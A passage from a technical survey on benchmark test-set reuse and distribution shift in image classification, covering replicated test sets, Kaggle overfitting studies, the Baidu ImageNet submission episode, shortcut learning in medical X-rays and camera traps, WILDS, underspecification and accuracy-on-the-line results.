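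LeNet-5, an early convolutional network, had an error rate of 0.82% on the official test digits, 0.81% on reconstructions of the same digits, and 1.08% on the 50,000 lost digits. Small errors in the reconstruction therefore do not explain the higher error rate on the lost digits. Other classifiers also did slightly worse on the lost digits.

| Classifier | Error on official test set | Error on lost digits |
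|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours (k = 3) | 2.95% | 3.19% |
| Perceptron, 800 hidden units | 1.61% | 2.02% |
| LeNet-5 | 0.82% | 1.08% |
| ResNet-18 | 0.41% | 0.51% |
| Best model tested | 0.24% | 0.32% |

After 25 years of reuse, accuracy on the old and new test sets differs by at most about 0.4 percentage points. Yadav and Bottou conclude that reuse harms a test set's reliability, but far less than people had feared.

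Even this small difference may not all be due to reuse. The perceptron's difference is the largest in the table, at about 2.9 standard errors if the digits are treated as independent. But many digits share a writer, so the true uncertainty is greater. That all the classifiers did worse on the lost digits adds little evidence, because a slightly easy official test set would raise all their scores. Nearest neighbours also did worse, although it has few settings that could have been tuned to the official test set. The lost digits also include some written by Census employees who are not in the official test set.

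The classifiers ranked almost the same on both sets, and the best model on the official digits was also the best on the lost ones. Yadav and Bottou attribute this to the advantage of paired tests. In their example, the first classifier misclassifies 40 of 10,000 digits that the second gets right, and the second misclassifies 10 that the first gets right. We can conclude with 95% confidence that the second is better, even if this is one of 4,545 planned comparisons. But after only 50 experiments, the margin of error on the first classifier's 2% error rate has grown to half a percentage point either way. A reused test set can therefore remain a good guide to which classifier is better after its exact scores have become unreliable.

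### What replication cannot separate

A new test set collected by repeating the original procedure cannot show exactly how much of a drop in accuracy comes from overfitting. For ImageNet, Engstrom and colleagues could not divide the remaining 3.6 points between overfitting to the test set and distribution shift, because nobody knows the classifiers' true accuracy on the original source. They also list biases they did not correct, such as a possible change in workers' standards between the two collections. If the standards did change, the old images would have passed two slightly different standards and the new ones only one, which would make the old images easier.

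Collecting new images by the original method also preserves any shortcut that works throughout the original source. If a network recognises a kind of fish by the hands of the anglers holding it, new Flickr photographs of anglers holding that fish will not reveal the mistake. Finding such shortcuts requires images from other sources, which a later section covers.

Recht and colleagues recommend that the makers of future datasets keep an extra test set hidden for several years to measure overfitting directly. If the makers draw both test sets at random from one pool and models later score lower on the hidden set by more than sampling error, that would be evidence of overfitting to the public one.

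## Contest records and tuning experiments on reused test sets

With a hidden test set drawn from the same pool as the public one, researchers can measure overfitting without the distribution shift that complicates rebuilt test sets. Kaggle normally creates such a set for each contest by dividing the test data at random into a public and a private part. Contestants receive all the test examples, without labels or any sign of which part each belongs to, and submit predictions for the whole set. During the contest they see only their score on the public part, and the score on the private part decides the winner.

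Contestants can adapt their models to the public scores but not to the private ones, so a gap between the two too large to be luck suggests overfitting.

### Over a hundred Kaggle contests

Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019) made this comparison for 120 classification contests in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*. Each contest had at least 1,000 entries, and 34 of the contests used accuracy as the score. For each contest, the researchers plotted every entry's private score against its public score. If contestants had mostly overfitted, public scores would have kept rising while private scores stayed flat.

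In 33 of the 34 accuracy contests, public and private scores rose together and stayed nearly equal. The exception used motion-sensor readings, so all the image contests among the 34 followed the pattern. These include Dogs vs. Cats, with 1,225 entries, and a contest to classify product photographs for the retailer Cdiscount, with 5,859. The Cdiscount contest is especially good evidence because it had 530,455 public and 1,237,727 private test items. At 75% accuracy, chance alone would separate its two scores by only about 0.07 percentage points. Even among the best tenth of entries, public and private scores agreed closely. A contest based on CIFAR-10 is much weaker evidence, since its public part had only 300 images and a standard error of about 1.7 points at 90% accuracy.

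Roelofs and colleagues also calculated how often a random division of the test set would produce a gap as large as the one they observed. In most of the four largest accuracy contests, large gaps were more common than expected by chance. They were most common among the best tenth of entries and least common among teams' first entries, which is the pattern slight overfitting would produce. But many entries probably came from similar programs, so their scores would deviate together, and with a large test set even a trivial gap is statistically significant. In one of these contests, run for an insurance problem, the best entries scored about one point too high on the public part.

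Five accuracy contests had unusually large average gaps. Three of these had a public or private part with at most 209 examples. In the other two, the organisers had not divided the examples independently at random. One used brain recordings from only seven people, and the other, the motion-sensor contest, used pieces cut from long recordings.

Some image contests with other scoring rules were also exceptions. The organisers of contests on fish species, cervical cancer screening and lung scans (the 2017 Data Science Bowl) released their test sets in two stages. In the Data Science Bowl, the second set of scans also differed from the first. The gaps in such contests may come from distribution shift rather than overfitting. Roelofs and colleagues suggest that distribution shift may be a more pressing problem than test-set reuse, and that 10,000 test examples is a reasonable minimum.

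Kaggle's contest results may understate the risk of overfitting to a reused test set in other settings. Contestants know that hidden examples will decide the winner, so they have a reason to distrust a high public score. Researchers who publish their accuracy on ImageNet's validation images usually face no such final test.

### Baidu and the ImageNet server

In May 2015, ImageNet (2015) announced that one group had used several accounts to get around the test server's limit of two submissions a week. In June, ImageNet identified the group as a team from the Chinese search company Baidu. Between 28 November 2014 and 13 May 2015, the team made at least 200 submissions from at least 30 accounts, including more than 40 in five days. The limit would have allowed about 48 in that time.

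Baidu had claimed a record error rate of 4.58%, compared with 4.8% for Google and 4.94% for Microsoft, according to The Register (2015). An answer counts as wrong only if the correct label is not among the classifier's five best guesses. With 100,000 test images, the standard error of each score is about 0.07 percentage points. If Baidu had submitted 200 equally good systems that made independent mistakes, the highest score would have exceeded their true accuracy by about 0.18 points, which is most of Baidu's 0.22-point lead over Google.

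The real gain from luck was probably smaller, because the organisers were concerned about many slightly different versions of one system. If, for any two versions, one was right and the other wrong on 1% of the images, choosing the luckiest would gain only about 0.06 points. The organisers also objected that the team could have used the scores to decide which methods to develop further. The number of submissions alone is not enough to estimate how much that helped.

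The organisers ruled that the results were not directly comparable with other teams' and asked the team to submit nothing for 12 months. The team apologised. Chen, writing in the South China Morning Post, reported that Baidu first called the excess submissions an "honest mistake". Baidu later dismissed a team leader who, it said, had directed junior engineers to exceed the limit.

### Tuning every network on the test set

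Much reuse of test sets breaks no contest rule. The official ImageNet example for PyTorch, a widely used programming library, measures accuracy on the validation images after every pass through the training set and keeps the best version of the network. Researchers often then report accuracy on those same images. Fregonara and colleagues found the same practice in the published code for several vision transformers, some of which calls the validation set the "test" set. They measured its effect on CIFAR-10 as follows:

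1. They drew 60,000 images from the pooled collection for training, putting each image back after drawing it. This left about 22,000 images undrawn, which they divided equally into a validation set and a test set.
2. They trained a network with 30 random combinations of settings, including the step size, the length of training and the starting weights.
3. They picked the version with the highest validation accuracy and the version with the highest test accuracy.
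4. They subtracted the first version's test accuracy from the second's. The difference is the inflation due to tuning on the test set.

They repeated this 30 times for each of eight network designs, training 7,200 networks in all. The average inflation ranged from 0.08 to 0.18 percentage points across the designs. The inflation was zero in 48% of the repetitions, almost always because the same version scored highest on both sets.

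The gain disappeared on CIFAR-10.1, the rebuilt test set, where the versions chosen by test accuracy averaged 86.12% and those chosen by validation accuracy averaged 86.16%. The extra test accuracy therefore came from luck with the particular images in the original test set.

Fregonara and colleagues ran the same experiment on MNIST-1D, a synthetic dataset of one-dimensional signals inspired by MNIST, and on three small language tasks. The standard errors in the table are calculated from the average accuracy on each benchmark.

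| Benchmark | Test examples per run | Standard error of a score | Average inflation | Range across eight models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 11,040 | 0.23 points | 0.12 points | 0.08–0.18 |
| CoLA (grammar) | 1,763 | 0.9 points | 0.6 points | 0.20–0.85 |
| MRPC (paraphrases) | 750 | 1.3 points | 1.3 points | 0.99–1.58 |
| MNIST-1D | 736 | 1.8 points | 1.1 points | 0.72–1.56 |
| RTE (logical inference) | 509 | 2.1 points | 1.8 points | 1.26–2.81 |

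On every benchmark, the average inflation was between about half and one standard error, so the larger effects on small benchmarks come mostly from noisier scores. For a classifier with 80% accuracy on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, the standard error is 0.18 points, so a similar search might inflate the score by 0.1 or 0.2 points.

Tuning all the models on the test set hardly changed their rankings. The order stayed the same on CIFAR-10, MNIST-1D and RTE. On each of the other two benchmarks, one pair of neighbouring models with nearly equal scores swapped places. The comparison was much less fair when one model was tuned on the test set and its rivals on the validation set. Across the five benchmarks, 18 of the 40 models could overtake at least one rival this way. On CIFAR-10, for example, a VGG network rose from 93.58% to 93.71%, enough to pass a ResNet at 93.61%.

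The unchanged ranking on CIFAR-10 is weak evidence, because most of the networks were too far apart in accuracy to swap places. Inflation differed by at most 0.1 points between designs, and only one neighbouring pair was closer than that. The other benchmarks provide stronger evidence, but none of them consists of photographs.

The search was also a mild form of reuse, because it tried only 30 settings per run and chose them at random, without using earlier scores. Fregonara and colleagues acknowledge that a developer who tunes by hand, or a program that learns from earlier results, could overfit more. When they tried 100 settings for one MNIST-1D model, with 10,000 test examples, the inflation was still small compared with the variation between runs.

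### Similar models make similar mistakes

If the 30 versions of a CIFAR-10 network had been equally good and had made independent mistakes, the highest-scoring one would, by chance, have scored about 0.46 points above its true accuracy. The measured inflation was only about a quarter of that. One reason is that some settings really are better than others, and this shows in both validation and test scores. Another is that the versions tend to fail on the same images.

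Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) studied such shared mistakes in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*. They define the similarity of two classifiers as the probability that both are right or both are wrong about an image. If their error rates are e₁ and e₂ and their mistakes are independent, the similarity is

e₁e₂ + (1 − e₁)(1 − e₂).

For 66 ImageNet networks, this formula gives an average of 0.62, but the measured average was 0.85. All 66 networks were right on 27.8% of the images and all were wrong on 4.7%. If their mistakes were independent, then at their average accuracy of 75.6%, all 66 would be right on almost none of the images.

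The more similar two networks are, the less their scores tend to differ by chance. For two equally accurate networks with similarity s, the standard error of the difference between their scores on n images is √((1 − s)/n). On 50,000 images, it falls from 0.28 percentage points at a similarity of 0.62 to 0.17 percentage points at 0.85.

The union bound is loose for similar networks, because they tend to score unusually high on the same test sets. For a network i and a reference network 1, Mania and colleagues' improved version uses

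P(i is too high by ε, and 1 is too high by less than ε − t).

This probability is small if the two networks are similar, because their scores would have to err by different amounts on the same images. The bound adds up these probabilities for all the other networks, plus the chance that network 1's score is too high by ε − t. We can choose t to make the total as small as possible.

The ordinary union bound guarantees with 95% confidence that 257,397 networks with 75.6% accuracy can all be tested on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images and every score will be within one percentage point of the network's true accuracy. Accounting for similarity between the networks raises the number of networks about fourfold. Both figures apply to networks fixed in advance. If developers design networks in response to earlier scores, the proof requires a similarity condition on every network they might have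 built, which would be very hard to check.

Automatic design searches also produce similar networks. In a search on CIFAR-10, 20 randomly selected designs had an average accuracy of 96.8% and an average similarity of 97.5%. The similarity would have been about 94% if their mistakes were independent. Similarity between networks doesn't rule out real progress, since two networks with a similarity of 85% can still differ in accuracy by up to 15 points.

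### More classes make overfitting harder

Feldman and colleagues proposed the number of classes as another reason. In the majority-vote attack on two classes, the attacker can flip every label in a low-scoring list of guesses. With ten classes, the attacker learns from a low score that many guesses are wrong, but not which of the other nine labels to use instead.

The minimum number of queries mentioned earlier comes from their proof that, with m classes, n test images and k queries, an attacker with no prior knowledge of the labels can beat guessing by at most the order of

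√(k log n / (nm))

while k is small compared with n/m. Their own fast attack is guaranteed a gain of the order of √(k / (nm²)). By that formula, going from two classes to ten multiplies the number of queries needed for the same gain by 25. In simulations with 100,000 random labels, the increase was closer to seven- or eightfold.

A good classifier removes much of this protection by ruling out most labels. In Feldman and colleagues' attack on ImageNet, described earlier, the starting network had the correct label among its top two choices 85.3% of the time. After 5,200 queries, an attack that used the network's scores for all 1,000 classes gained 0.42 points. Attacking only the 10,000 images on which the network was least confident raised the gain to 1.44 points. Also limiting the choice to the top two labels for each of those images produced the three-point gain.

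A large number of classes cannot be the main reason overfitting on Kaggle was mild. Dogs vs. Cats has only two classes, and 40 of the 120 contests used a score designed for two-class problems, where results were broadly similar to those of the accuracy contests. Similarity between models could explain the results for any number of classes, but Mania and colleagues measured it only for image classifiers.

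Blum and Hardt offered a third explanation: developers respond mainly to clear improvements over the previous best, much as the Ladder does. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) shows that this protection can fail when a benchmark reports several measures and developers can ask for the best score under any weighting of them. In the worst case, the number of test examples needed grows exponentially with the number of measures. In attacks on four language-model benchmarks, richer feedback led to larger false gains and to winners that more often failed to come first on fresh examples.

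A more general explanation is based on how much information passes from the test set to the model. Choosing one of 30 settings conveys less than five bits, whereas training on the test images can convey all their labels. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) describes a proposal by Arora and Zhang to estimate overfitting from the length of a model's description. The description is written for an imaginary referee who knows the field but has no information that could have leaked from the test set.

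### Testing for dependence without new images

Researchers may still be able to detect overfitting with the old images if nobody kept a hidden test set. Werpachowski, György and Szepesvári (2019) developed a test for this in *Detecting Overfitting via Adversarial Examples*. An adversarial example is an image that someone has altered slightly to make a classifier fail. For ImageNet, the researchers made these by shifting each image up to five pixels horizontally and vertically, which should not change what it shows.

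Their method works as follows:

1. If the classifier gets a test image wrong, leave the image alone.
2. If the classifier gets it right, look for shifted versions that it gets wrong, and replace the image with the one on which it is most confident in its wrong answer. If there are none, leave the image alone.
3. Count the errors on the resulting images, giving an error on image x a weight of 1/(1 + n(x)), where n(x) is the number of neighbouring images that step 2 would replace with x.
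4. Compare this weighted error rate with the ordinary one.

The weights correct for the deliberate search for mistakes. Suppose the classifier gets one version of a photograph wrong, and step 2 would replace three neighbouring versions with it. If all four versions were originally equally likely to be in the test set, the misclassified one now appears four times as often, so each appearance counts as a quarter of an error. If the classifier is independent of the test set, its weighted and ordinary error rates therefore have the same expected value.

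If the classifier has overfitted to the exact test images, its ordinary error rate is too low. The weighted error rate should be less affected because it also uses shifted images that the classifier has not seen. A large difference between the two rates is evidence that the classifier depends on the test set.

As a check, Werpachowski and colleagues applied the method to a VGG network and the ImageNet training images, on which the network depended. The method detected this dependence at 99.9994% confidence when it used all 1,271,167 images. It found no evidence of dependence on the test set (p = 0.96), and none for a ResNet-50 design that they had trained 120 times.

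These negative results are weak evidence, because the method also did not detect the VGG network's dependence on its training images when it was run on about as many of them as there were test images. The method assumes that shifted versions of an image are equally likely, so it doesn't suit collections of centred images such as MNIST and CIFAR-10.

### Rankings and absolute scores

In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Moritz Hardt argues that the main scientific product of benchmarks is the ranking of models rather than their scores. Accuracy often changes a lot even between similar datasets, while the order of the models stays much the same. For example, rankings on CIFAR-10 largely agree with those on ImageNet. Researchers built ImageNot, a collection of noisy web images that matches ImageNet in size but otherwise differs from it as much as possible. When they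 trained the main network designs of the ImageNet era on it from scratch, the models ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

The tuning experiment suggests one reason. If everyone tunes on the same test set to a similar extent, all the scores rise by similar amounts and the differences between them hardly change. Testing the models on the same images also removes much of the luck from the comparison, as in the paired tests described earlier.

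This defence of rankings works less well for models that are nearly equal. Roelofs and colleagues chose not to study changes of rank on Kaggle because entries with almost the same accuracy can change places by chance, without any overfitting. The problem is severe on MNIST, where the best methods reach about 99.87% accuracy, according to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025). That is 13 errors on 10,000 images. If a rival makes the same 13 errors and four more, the two classifiers differ only on those four images. Even if they were equally good, one of them would get all four right and the other all four wrong one time in eight.

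Rankings can also mislead if developers have prepared their models differently. Only one team may have tuned on the test set, or only one model may have trained on web data that resembles the test. Hardt raises the web-data problem for language models and suggests training every model on the same task-specific data before comparing them.

The ImageNot researchers retrained every design on the new images, so their result shows that better designs for learning from ImageNet were also better for learning from ImageNot. It does not show that a classifier already trained on ImageNet would keep its rank on images from elsewhere. Even a reliable ranking does not show whether the best classifier is good enough to use. A hospital, for example, needs to know the rate at which a program will miss tumours.

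### Practices that the evidence supports

Organisers can withhold the test labels, as ImageNet did for its official test set, so that nobody can train on them. *BatchBench* (2026), a leaderboard for microscope images of cells, also withholds the images. Teams submit their training code, and the organisers' server runs it on the private test images. The code may adapt itself to these images without their labels, so the score measures accuracy after any adaptation.

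Submission limits have less support from the contest records. Roelofs and colleagues question whether restricting test-set reuse makes results more reliable at all. In theory, limits should matter most when the test set is small or the leading scores are very close, as they were when Baidu claimed its record. The Baidu case also shows that a weekly limit does little unless organisers can detect teams with several accounts.

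A final test set used only once gives a better check, because no earlier score on it can have influenced the models. It loses this advantage if organisers keep reporting scores on it. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) cites the ARC Prize, a contest based on abstract visual puzzles. By 2024, its organisers had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks, and they acknowledged a risk of overfitting even though the tasks had stayed private.

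Fregonara and colleagues want researchers who tune on the test set to disclose it, though they do not want the practice to become normal. Disclosure lets a later team compare its model with others tuned in the same way, instead of comparing a validation-tuned score with an inflated one. If researchers also report how many settings they tried and how they chose them, readers can judge whether the tuning resembled the random searches in the experiment or relied more on earlier test scores.

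## Tests on images from other places, cameras and populations

When a developer splits one pool of images at random, the training and test images come from the same photographers, cameras and places. If nearly all the cows in the pool stand on grass, a network can use the grass to recognise them and still do well on the test set. The grass is then a shortcut, because it predicts the label in this pool but may not elsewhere. Even the small distribution shifts in the rebuilt versions of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet lowered scores by several points, and a new hospital or camera can change the images much more.

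### Cows on grass and cows on the beach

Suppose that 95% of the cow photographs in a source show grass and 5% show a beach. A network correctly labels 99% of the cows on grass but only 40% of those on a beach. Its accuracy on cow photographs from this source is

0.95 × 99% + 0.05 × 40% ≈ 96%.

A random test set has about the same mix of scenes as the training set, so the network scores about 96% on it. The network is 99% accurate on one scene and 40% on the other, so where the two are equally common, its accuracy is only (99% + 40%) / 2 = 69.5%. Adding more test images from the original source would only make the 96% estimate more precise.

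The network need not have memorised any image. If the developer left one cow image out of the training set, thousands of other images of cows on grass would remain, and the network would still recognise the omitted cow. That image's memorisation score would therefore be close to zero. Training accuracy could also be 96%, leaving no generalisation gap.

A test set with 1,000 cow photographs would contain about 50 beach scenes, with a standard deviation of 7. The standard error of the network's 40% accuracy on 50 beach images is √(0.4 × 0.6 / 50), or 6.9 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from about 26% to 54%. This interval is wide, but it is more than enough to show that the network does worse on beaches. The developer will miss the problem only if nobody has sorted the test images by scene. Overall accuracy barely reflects it, because recognising 60% of the beach cows instead of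 40% would raise the total score by only one percentage point.

Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, illustrate the problem with a commercial recognition program's labels for three photographs of cows. The program's top label for a cow in an Alpine pasture was "cow". For one of the two photographs of cows on a beach, its five most confident labels included no animal; for the other, the only animal label was "mammal". Three photographs cannot show how common the problem is.

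### X-rays from other hospitals

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained networks on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital, or both. They tested the networks on X-rays of new patients from these hospitals and on X-rays from a third hospital system, in Indiana. The study used 158,323 X-rays in all.

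They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a network gives a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia a higher score than a randomly chosen one without. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| Training hospitals | AUC on new patients, same hospitals | AUC at the other training hospital | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 | 0.756 |
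| Both | 0.931 | – | 0.815 |

The network trained on both hospitals did no worse in Indiana than at either of its own hospitals. When Zech and colleagues tested it on each training hospital separately, its AUC was only 0.733 at the NIH and 0.805 at Mount Sinai. It appears to be the best network, and to lose the most in Indiana, because its AUC on the pooled test set was 0.931, and that higher figure is the one that needs explaining.

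The explanation is that 34.2% of Mount Sinai's X-rays were positive for pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of the NIH's. When a positive and a negative X-ray are drawn at random from the pooled test set, the positive one is from Mount Sinai and the negative one from the NIH nearly three times in four. A network that can tell the hospitals apart can rank all of these pairs correctly, whatever the lungs look like. Ranking the X-rays by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861.

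Zech and colleagues trained a network to tell the hospitals apart, and it correctly identified the source of more than 99.9% of the X-rays from the NIH and from Mount Sinai. The network used the metal tokens that technicians place in the picture to mark left and right, but most other parts of an image were also enough to identify the hospital.

To test whether networks use such differences, the researchers selected groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every group, 5% of patients had pneumonia, but the researchers varied how those cases were divided between the hospitals.

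| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at the NIH | AUC on new patients, same hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly a patient's hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the networks did on new patients from the same hospitals. None of this improvement carried over to Indiana. The networks may have become worse there, but the Indiana collection had only 39 cases of pneumonia, so those figures are uncertain. For the balanced group, for example, the 95% interval runs from 0.645 to 0.819.

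A network can learn similar shortcuts within one hospital. At Mount Sinai, the wards and the emergency department used portable X-ray machines from different manufacturers, and a network could tell the two departments' images apart every time. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%). A program built for a single hospital can therefore still rely partly on recognising the machine.

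### COVID-19 and the arrows on the image

In 2020, researchers built thousands of programs to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays and CT scans. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, examined what such programs relied on. According to Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, they built a network representative of dozens of published ones and trained hundreds of variants, which performed worse on X-rays from other sources.

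To find the cause, they then mapped the image regions that most affected a network's answer. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but sometimes arrows, text or the corners of the picture. When the researchers swapped the written markers between a positive and a negative X-ray, the networks' outputs changed. The patient's position also mattered, according to the Allen School (2021), the University of Washington department where the three work.

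The team also trained networks on a second dataset, in which the positive and negative X-rays came from similar sources. Healthcare in Europe reports that the performance of these networks dropped on outside X-rays too, so the similar sources evidently still differed in ways that a network could use.

Some shortcuts can be found in a dataset before anyone trains a diagnostic network on it. In 2023, *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* described networks that each test for one suspected shortcut, such as a difference in sharpness or contrast. If such a network can separate the COVID-19 cases from the others, the shortcut exists. The paper reported both shortcuts in COVIDx, a public collection put together by computer scientists, but in none of the three collections curated by medical professionals. This method can only find shortcuts that someone has thought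 to test for.

Performance can also fall within one hospital. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, tested a COVID-19 network on two sets of patients from the same institution. Its AUC was 0.76 on the set its training data came from and 0.67 on the other, which included patients from almost a year later.

### Cameras in new places

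A camera trap is a fixed camera that takes a picture when an animal sets it off. The background hardly changes between pictures, so a network can easily learn to depend on the background. Beery and colleagues used 57,868 pictures from 20 camera traps in the American Southwest to measure how networks perform at new sites.

One study trained a network on pictures taken on even-numbered days at ten sites, then tested it on pictures from odd-numbered days at the same sites and on pictures from nine new sites. Alternating the days kept the seasons the same in training and testing. The error rates below leave out pictures with no animal.

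| Input to the network | Error at training sites | Error at new sites |
|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | 19.1% | 41.0% |
| Picture cropped to the animal | 8.1% | 19.6% |

The error rate more than doubled in both cases. Cropping away most of the background made the network much more accurate at both old and new sites, but it did not remove the difference in accuracy between them. The crops still differ in lighting and camera angle, and some background remains around the animal. The mix of species probably does not explain the difference, because it was similar overall at the two groups of sites.

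Researchers still use these pictures to test newer models. For example, *WildIng* (2026), which presents a method for recognising animals in unfamiliar regions, uses them alongside photographs from the African savanna, where the landscape and the species both differ.

### The WILDS benchmark

In *WILDS*, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) assembled ten datasets whose test data come from new places, times or groups of people. Four are for image classification.

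| Task | What changes | Measure | Without the shift | With the shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals in camera-trap pictures | New cameras | Macro F1 | 47.0 | 31.0 |
| Tumours in tissue slides (Camelyon17) | New hospital | Accuracy | 93.2% | 70.3% |
| Genetic treatments of cells | New laboratory batches | Accuracy | 39.8% | 29.9% |
| Land use in satellite images | Later years | Accuracy in the worst region | 48.6% | 32.3% |

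(Macro F1 combines the share of a species' pictures that the network finds with the share of its detections that are correct. It then averages the result over all species equally, so that rare ones count as much as common ones.)

Comparing scores on old and new images can exaggerate the effect of a shift, because the new images may be harder. Wheat, for example, grows more densely in some regions, which makes individual heads harder to pick out whatever the network was trained on. For the cell and satellite images, Koh and colleagues therefore tested on the same type of image and changed the training set. The figure without the shift comes from a network that had also trained on images from the new batches or years. That network scored higher, which shows that the task could be learned on those images and that the other network lacked suitable training images.

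Koh and colleagues deliberately chose datasets with large drops in performance, so the benchmark does not show how often a change of source lowers performance. They left out other datasets in which realistic shifts made little difference, including one on recognising objects in images taken from cars in different locations.

On the tissue slides, three training methods designed to cope with distribution shift reached between 59.5% and 68.4% accuracy at the new hospital, compared with 70.3% for ordinary training. On the camera-trap pictures, one of these methods raised macro F1 from 31.0 to 32.8, and the other two lowered it.

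### Equal scores, different behaviour

Two networks can have the same held-out accuracy and still behave differently on images from elsewhere. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet. The copies differed only in their random seed, which determines the starting weights and the order of the training images. The researchers also prepared 30 copies of BiT, a larger network first trained on about 300 million web images. These copies shared that first stage and differed only in the final training on ImageNet.

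The researchers tested all the copies on two existing test sets: ObjectNet, which shows objects in varied settings and positions, and ImageNet-C, which contains artificially degraded versions of ImageNet's validation images. The table gives the average accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets.

| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation images | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
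| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |
| ImageNet, changed brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ImageNet, motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| ImageNet, changed contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| ImageNet, pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |

The accuracy of the ResNet-50 copies varied more than 20 times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. Their small differences in validation accuracy did not predict which would do better on these images. On ObjectNet, the copies scored similarly overall but made different mistakes. Two copies gave different labels to 51% of the pictures, compared with 25% for ImageNet pictures of the same classes.

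These variations are small compared with the average drops. All 50 copies of ResNet-50 did badly on ObjectNet, so choosing a different seed would not have prevented the drop. The variation matters more when a developer has to pick one network to use, because the validation score doesn't help them choose between copies.

D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many networks with equally good held-out scores that behave differently elsewhere. They distinguish this from cases in which a shortcut improves the held-out score, such as a skin-cancer network that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks reflected the doctors' judgement, so the network with the best possible held-out accuracy would have to use them. With underspecification, a network that ignores the shortcut can score just as well, but the training procedure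 doesn't favour it.

They found a similar effect in ten networks for detecting diabetic eye disease, which were identical except for the random starting weights of their final training. The networks' performance varied more on images from a type of camera absent from the training set than on the standard test set. The new camera's test set was much smaller (287 images compared with 3,712), but a statistical test indicated that this alone was unlikely to explain the difference (p = 0.007).

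### When held-out accuracy predicts accuracy elsewhere

For many kinds of shift, a network that does better on the original test set also does better on images from elsewhere. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, tested more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to vision transformers. They converted accuracies to probits and plotted each model's accuracy on the new images against its held-out accuracy. Scores on rebuilt test sets also formed nearly straight lines on this scale.

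They used R² to measure how closely the points followed a line. R² is the share of the variation in the new scores that the line accounts for, and it equals 1 when every point is on the line.

| Original source | New source | R² |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | STL-10, a similar collection | 0.995 |
| CIFAR-10 | ImageNet pictures of the same ten classes | 0.991 |
| Satellite images before 2013 | Later images, worst region | 0.984 |
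| Camera traps, networks pretrained on ImageNet | New cameras | 0.881 |
| Camera traps, networks trained from scratch | New cameras | 0.536 |

Changing a CIFAR-10 model's size, training time or number of training images moved it along the line but rarely off it. A developer who improves the held-out score can therefore usually expect some improvement on these other collections too.

Accuracy in the new source was often much lower than held-out accuracy, even though the two followed a line. A developer needs labelled images from that source, not just held-out accuracy, to find out where the line is.

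Miller and colleagues offer a simple mathematical model of how such a line can arise. An image consists of d numbers. Its class determines their average, and random noise is added to each. In the new source, the distance between the class averages is α times as large and the noise is γ times as large, and the averages also move in a random direction. For any linear classifier that does not depend on that direction, with large d,

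Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) ≈ (α / γ) × Φ⁻¹(held-out accuracy),

where Φ⁻¹ converts an accuracy to its probit. If α = 0.7 and γ = 1, a classifier with 95% held-out accuracy gets about 87.5% in the new source, and one with 99% gets about 94.8%. Both lose accuracy, but the better one stays ahead.

The random direction matters because, in a space with many dimensions, a random movement hardly affects the one direction that a given classifier uses. The relationship can break down if an adversary who knows the classifiers chooses the movement. It may also break down without an adversary, if a change of hospital removes the marker on which a network relies.

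These results are compatible with those of D'Amour and colleagues. Miller and colleagues compared models ranging from weak to strong, and across that range a difference of a few points between random seeds hardly affects the line. D'Amour and colleagues compared networks with almost identical held-out scores, so only those small differences remain.

### Where the prediction fails

On the Camelyon17 tissue slides, Miller and colleagues found no clear linear relationship between held-out accuracy and accuracy at a new hospital. Networks with 95% held-out accuracy scored from about 50% to 95% on the new hospital's slides. The two classes are equally common, so the worst of these networks did no better than guessing. The best did about as well as on the held-out set, so the new slides are not especially hard in themselves. The differences come from what each network learned, and they could not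 be seen in held-out accuracy.

Hospitals stain and scan tissue differently, which probably accounts for much of the shift. Training on strongly altered copies of the images reduced but did not remove the variation between networks. Pretraining on ImageNet did not make the held-out score a better predictor of accuracy on images from other hospitals.

Some artificial changes also weaken the linear relationship. When Miller and colleagues added independent random noise to every pixel of CIFAR-10's test images, R² was 0.44. When they used noise with the same correlations between pixels as in CIFAR-10, R² was 0.93. This fits their mathematical model, which predicts a line if the new source changes the scale of the variation but not its pattern. A developer can't use the model to predict which kind of change a new hospital will bring.

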